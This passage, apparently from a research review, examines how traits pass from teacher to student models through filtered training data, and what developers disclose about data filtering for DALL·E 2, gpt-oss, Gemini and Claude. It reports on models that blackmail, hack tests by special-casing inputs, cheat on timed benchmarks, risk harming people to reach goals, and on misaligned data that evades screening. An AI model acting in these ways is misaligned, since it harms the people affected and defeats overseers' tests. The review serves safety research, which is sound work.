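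*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why it matters that the teacher and student share an internal layout. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction. This shift has an obvious effect on answers about animals and a small, arbitrary effect on which numbers the teacher picks. A student with the same layout can best imitate the numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the love of owls. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student barely picked up the trait. In a different model, the same numbers don't correspond to such a shift. Directions taken from an Olmo model made that model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

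The main argument against subliminal learning as the explanation for Gemini's traits is that Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different parameters, as Google DeepMind's researchers point out. In the open replication, the teacher and student belonged to different model families. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of animal preferences from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became better at counting letters by learning from a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, but a Nemotron student trained on such answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

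More recent evidence weakens the argument. In October 2026 Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models that shared neither their starting parameters nor their training data. They trained small Pythia and OLMo models on numbers from teachers with a favorite animal, and counted how many students favored that animal more than every control did:

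| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits usually transferred only weakly between different models. Transfer was stronger with another form of distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. With that method, students with a different starting point from the teacher picked up the traits about as well as students with the same one. The table is the closer comparison to Google DeepMind's work, which trained on written answers, but most of these models had only 160 million parameters and the traits were simple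 preferences. Using different base models makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation for blackmail and date confusion, but no longer rules it out.

### Traces in acceptable answers

A simpler possibility is that some of the remaining answers show the trait too mildly for the judge to flag, and the student generalizes from this mild form to the obvious one.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, show how this can happen even when a filter removes every bad answer. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. An honest solution fails that test, while a hack passes it by treating that input as a special case. When instructed to pass the tests no matter what, the model produced hacks 28% of the time.

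The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest solutions and checked many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on those examples with the instruction removed. The model hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind, but less often when they left the instruction in place during training.

Although the solutions were honest, the reasoning before them mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. Some of the reasoning discussed a special case before settling on the correct code. The model trained on these examples therefore learned to think about passing the tests without being told to, and it sometimes acted on that thinking when solving new problems.

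Subliminal learning could have contributed, since teacher and student were the same model. To check, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already hacked often, but it was always higher than when the instruction remained in the training data. The content of the reasoning therefore explains at least part of the effect. The researchers had not run the decisive test, which would be to train on the code without the reasoning, and they confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

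A teacher model's attitude to safety can influence a student even when it is hard to see in the teacher's answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-32B to be more or less willing to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal. These teachers then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly. Students from other model families trained on these answers still moved toward their teacher's attitude. In a test where an AI manager must choose between its goal and human safety, a Granite student avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the reckless one.

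Tang and Yen traced part of this difference to divergence tokens, the points in an answer where the other teacher would have chosen a different next word. These made up about 2% of the tokens and were often words as ordinary as "how" or "rather". The researchers gave them a weight of 0 and measured the gap in harm avoidance between the two students again:

| Student | All tokens | Random tokens excluded | Divergence tokens excluded |
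|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

This token filter worked much better than random removal, but a large gap remained. It also requires a second teacher with the opposite trait, which a developer won't normally have. With Mistral models as teachers, students picked up the attitude less reliably, and one showed almost no difference. Students' compliance with plainly harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's attitude, so a student can pick up a trait from ordinary answers while its refusal behavior stays about the same.

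A student model may pick up a trait even when its training data doesn't contain a mild version of it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe tendencies passed through filtered records of agents at work, although the actions left in those records were, on average, less consequential than those in the control data. A student that only copied the actions should have become more cautious. The records could still be identified by the teacher's style. The teacher's plans were 9 to 14 words long, compared with about 65 for the unmodified model, and a simple count of words could separate the two sets perfectly.

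The evidence is mixed on whether mild examples explain why deletion failed for the Gemini traits. Google DeepMind considers this possible. If borderline answers were the main cause, stricter filtering for distress should have helped in the open replication, but it hardly did. However, a distress filter can miss a related habit it wasn't designed to detect, just as a blackmail filter would keep an ordinary role-play answer.

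### An inferred persona

Fine-tuning may also lead a model to infer what kind of assistant would give all of these answers, and then to behave like that assistant in situations the data didn't cover. Google DeepMind calls this the persona selection model. On this view, the trait belongs to a character, and any large set of the character's answers is enough to suggest that character.

Some invented numbers show why deletion would then achieve so little. Suppose the model weighs up two characters that it initially finds equally plausible, one that would blackmail and one that wouldn't, and each Gemini answer is just 0.1% more likely to come from the first. After 10,000 answers, the odds in favor of the first are

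1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000 to 1

Deleting 540 answers lowers them to 1.001^9,460, or about 13,000 to 1, which makes no practical difference. Now replace those 540 with answers that are each 2% more likely to come from the second character. The odds become

1.001^9,460 / 1.02^540 ≈ 0.29 to 1

and the model favors the character that doesn't blackmail. A small set of answers can outweigh a much larger one if each of them says more about the trait.

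The experiments give this idea only modest support. A strict choice between two characters would make a trait appear suddenly as the share of Gemini answers grows, but date confusion rose gradually. Google DeepMind's researchers still read the gradual rise as mild evidence for some kind of persona, because the trait strengthens as the data contains more of Gemini's answers. They consider a single "Gemini" character unlikely, since changing the teacher affected two of the three traits but not the third.

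The open replication tested one version of the idea, that a Qwen student trained on Gemma's answers might identify as Gemma and act distressed because its pretraining data described Google's models that way. The researcher deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it acted just as distressed. This counts against a persona based on the model's name, though the student could still have inferred a character from the tone of the answers.

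### Prompts that leave the behavior open

The fourth explanation is that the SFT prompts don't cover some situations. If no SFT example resembles a user who keeps insisting that the model is wrong, SFT doesn't teach the model how to react, and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. Deleting examples can't help, because it adds no guidance.

Google DeepMind's first experiment largely rules out the prompts as the main cause of blackmail and date confusion, because both traits changed with the teacher while the prompts stayed the same. Gemini's pretraining did not determine the traits either, since the same pretrained model lost both after training on Olmo's answers.

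Negative emotion fits this explanation better, because it depended more on the prompts and the pretrained model than on the teacher. But Gemini's own SFT data might also contain prompts that draw frustrated answers from the teacher, while Olmo's might not. The researchers did not investigate this, so the cause of the trait remains unknown.

The explanations are compatible. A teacher's answers could contain mild traces of a trait, the student could infer a character from them, and a lack of relevant prompts could let that character determine the student's behavior in the test. The deletion results count against the assumption behind most filters that the trait comes only from examples that visibly show it. Attempts to filter broad traits out of Olmo 3 failed in much the same way, although some of those traits were already present before SFT.

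### Choosing the new answers

Replacing answers requires a second teacher that lacks the trait, and the developer has to know which prompts to give it. Google DeepMind's researchers chose their subsets by guessing what might matter. Dates are an obvious guess for date confusion, but role-play is a less obvious one for blackmail, and a good guess may not exist for every trait.

The new teacher also passes on its own traits. In the open replication, Qwen3.5 9B's answers reduced blackmail, but the false claims about China also came from that model. A developer who used its answers to reduce blackmail could introduce the false claims, and would have to test for both.

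When Tang and Yen had another model reword the original teacher's answers, students still took on that teacher's attitude, and sometimes some of the rewriter's as well. A reworded answer keeps much of the original teacher's reasoning, whereas the successful replacements came from a model that answered the prompts from scratch.

Correcting the student afterward was not a full substitute either. Tang and Yen gave their students preference training that rewarded avoiding harm, which made all of them more cautious. But students of the reckless teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified one. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made the students less likely to avoid harm in this test.

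## What developers report about released models

Most of the experiments so far used small models that researchers trained for the purpose. Developers also edit the training data of models they release, and describe this in research posts and in the system cards or model cards that accompany new models. These reports can show that a developer used a method at full scale and still ended up with a useful product. They seldom show what the method achieved, because measuring that requires training a second model the same way on unedited data, which would roughly double the cost of pretraining. The data is usually secret, so outsiders can't repeat the work.

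Developers also run most of the safety tests themselves, and outside tests often address other questions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, but their agreement covered only the model's ability to do AI research. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it.

### DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 generates images from written descriptions, and OpenAI trained it on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), still one of the most informative developer reports, explains how OpenAI deleted sexual and violent images and then reweighted the rest.

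The researchers trained a classifier for each category on a few hundred examples and counterexamples, then improved it in two ways. To reduce false alarms, they set it to flag almost anything suspicious and had people label the flagged images. Because this could not reveal the bad images the classifier missed, they also trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labeled data, noted which bad images these versions tended to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar ones.

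OpenAI set the final filter's threshold to catch nearly all the bad images. The filter deleted about 5% of the collection, mostly images that did not violate OpenAI's content policy. The company accepted this loss because it is much easier to teach a model something new later through fine-tuning than to make it forget something.

OpenAI tested the filter by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Most reports lack such a control, but this one used a different model from the one OpenAI released. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent images when asked for them, but OpenAI gave no figures. Unexpectedly, filtering also increased the share of men in images for the prompt "a ceo", from a majority to nearly all.

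OpenAI suggested that images of women in the original collection may have been sexualized more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. Either would make the filter delete more images of women than of men. The captions supported this, since filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" only 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common at first, filtering would have left about 91 uses of "woman" for every 100 of "man". That shift looks small next to the change in the images of chief executives, so the filter may have had a larger effect on the images relevant to that prompt, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance.

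### Estimating the weights

OpenAI corrected the imbalance with importance weights, using the unfiltered collection as the target population. Nobody can count how common each type of image is in such a large collection, so the researchers estimated the weights with another classifier. They showed it equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered collections and trained it to predict which collection each image *x* came from. The weight is

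w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

The classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from both collections, so by Bayes' rule this ratio equals q(x)/p(x), the usual importance weight. If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

OpenAI illustrated the idea with a collection of half cats and half dogs, from which a filter deletes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The formula gives these weights:

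| Animal | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | P(unfiltered) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |

Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

The method works only if the classifier is fairly crude. Every image in the filtered collection is also in the unfiltered one, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every surviving image the same weight (0.95 if the filter deleted 5% of the collection) and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore trained a simple linear classifier on the internal representations of a small CLIP model, which capture an image's general content. This classifier can detect that a broad category has become rarer without learning exactly which images the filter deletes.

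The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with these weights. On the prompts where they had found bias, it behaved much more like the unfiltered model. In the weighted captions, the reductions of 14% and 6% shrank to changes of about 1% in opposite directions, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" was within about 2% of its original value. These figures describe the weighted data, however, and OpenAI gave none for the model's images. It also did not report whether the weights made explicit images more common again, which is possible because the images that gain the most weight are likely to resemble the deleted ones.

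There are good reasons to expect weights to have a lasting effect in this case. The training data pairs many different images with the same caption, such as "a ceo", and is probably too large for the model to memorize. OpenAI also used the weights only for a modest correction. It deleted sexual and violent images, then used the weights to restore a balance that the deletion had disturbed.

Restoring the balance of the unfiltered collection could not remove the bias already in it. Later in 2022, OpenAI added a technique outside the training data for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. In an internal evaluation, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. For the next version, OpenAI made the filters less strict, which enlarged the training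 set and reduced the bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. DALL·E 3 also had safeguards besides the filters, such as ChatGPT's refusals.

### Deleting near-duplicates

The clearest before-and-after result in the DALL·E 2 report concerns copying. OpenAI's earlier models sometimes reproduced training images. The researchers generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred copies. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same clock face showing different times.

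OpenAI then deleted all but one image from each group of near-duplicates, which removed almost a quarter of the collection. Comparing every pair would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of checks, so the researchers sorted the images into clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. In a test on a subset of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs with one clustering and 97% with five different clusterings combined.

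A model trained on the remaining images copied none of them on the same 50,000 prompts. The deletion did not reduce quality, since human evaluators slightly preferred this model's images to those of a model trained on the full collection. The models had copied images that the collection contained many times in slightly different forms. Filtering probably worked so well because this cause was narrow and easy to find, whereas broad traits rarely have such an identifiable source.

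### What recent model reports disclose

Recent reports on language models describe filtering but rarely measure its effect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which introduced two open-weight reasoning models, gives somewhat more detail than most. OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the models' pretraining data.

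OpenAI also sampled several biology datasets about half as often when training gpt-oss, according to its accompanying paper on malicious fine-tuning, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). Like DALL·E 2, gpt-oss therefore combined filtering with reweighting. But OpenAI did not publish how much text it deleted or how a version trained on unfiltered data would have performed. Halving the biology text may have had little effect by itself, because models in Roland and colleagues' experiment still learned the targeted subjects almost as well when the filter missed half of the material.

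Independent researchers can test gpt-oss on biology questions because its weights are public. They can't attribute a low score to the filter, though, because the models' size or the rest of the training data could also have caused it. The controlled pretraining experiments described earlier are much better evidence of what such filters do.

OpenAI states that it used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool for detecting harmful content, to help keep harmful or sensitive material out of GPT-5's training data. It gives sexual content involving minors as an example. The statement does not show how the model would have behaved without this filtering.

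Google's descriptions are similarly general. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists safety filtering alongside deduplication and quality filtering, and mentions removing pornographic content, violent content and child sexual abuse material "on a case-by-case basis". In July 2026, Google gave nearly the same account in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models*, a European Union disclosure form that covers the Gemini 3 Pro family. The wording is weaker there, saying only that processing "may" involve filtering harmful content. In the section for listing large public datasets, Google described sectors such as education and government but did not name any datasets. Neither document shows whether Google filters out text about biological weapons, for example.

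Anthropic discloses even less about its filters. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but not what the classifiers detect. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported no meaningful change in the corresponding section of the next system card. Anthropic's researchers published a controlled test of a filter for weapons-related text in 2025, but the September description does not specify whether the company used that filter for the 5.1 models.

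In the same system card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model therefore retained or could work out a good deal of dangerous knowledge, whatever material the company filtered out. Fable 5.1 has identical weights, and its stricter limits on biology come from additional safeguards. If Fable refused more biology questions than Mythos, the cause would be those safeguards rather than different training data.

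Refusal scores can also depend on the instructions a model receives. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the results. A score from the finished product reflects the training data, the later training and the prompt together.

A developer's report that it screened all its training data would not guarantee that its model is safe. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data built to look harmless can pass screening and still make a model misaligned.

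### Gemini with and without its later training

As noted earlier, Google DeepMind found that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only SFT after pretraining scored much like the production models. This comparison provides measurements, but of a training stage rather than a filter. It included several kinds of test:

- For harmful requests, the researchers measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer, and how often it refused harmless prompts that looked harmful.
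- For dilemmas, they adapted Petri, an automated auditing tool, to pose each problem in a single prompt. Another model judged whether the response was misaligned and whether the model seemed aware that it was being tested.
- For cheating, they asked the models to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script that the models were not allowed to edit, and counted how often they cheated in any way.
- For everyday use, they ran the models on 50,000 random, anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had automatic graders look for unwanted behavior in the answers and the reasoning.

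The close match across these tests surprised the researchers. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and that changes to SFT can therefore have a large effect. If later training mostly preserves these properties, an improvement made through the SFT data has a good chance of reaching the released model.

That last step is plausible but untested. In the comparison, later training preserved the behavior that Gemini's usual SFT data had produced, but it might not preserve a different behavior equally well. Google DeepMind changed some of Gemini's traits by replacing teacher answers in the SFT data, but did not track those changes through reinforcement learning to a production model.

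The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT and pretraining, because it doesn't include scores for the pretrained models alone. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked for that breakdown. Another suggested that the dilemma tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes. Similar scores on the everyday prompts are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers believe many of the behaviors their graders flagged were false alarms. Two models could have similar totals mainly because the graders made similar mistakes on both.

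The researchers warn against applying the result to other model families or to future versions of Gemini. In Ai2's Olmo models, for example, DPO weakened safety behavior that was present after SFT.
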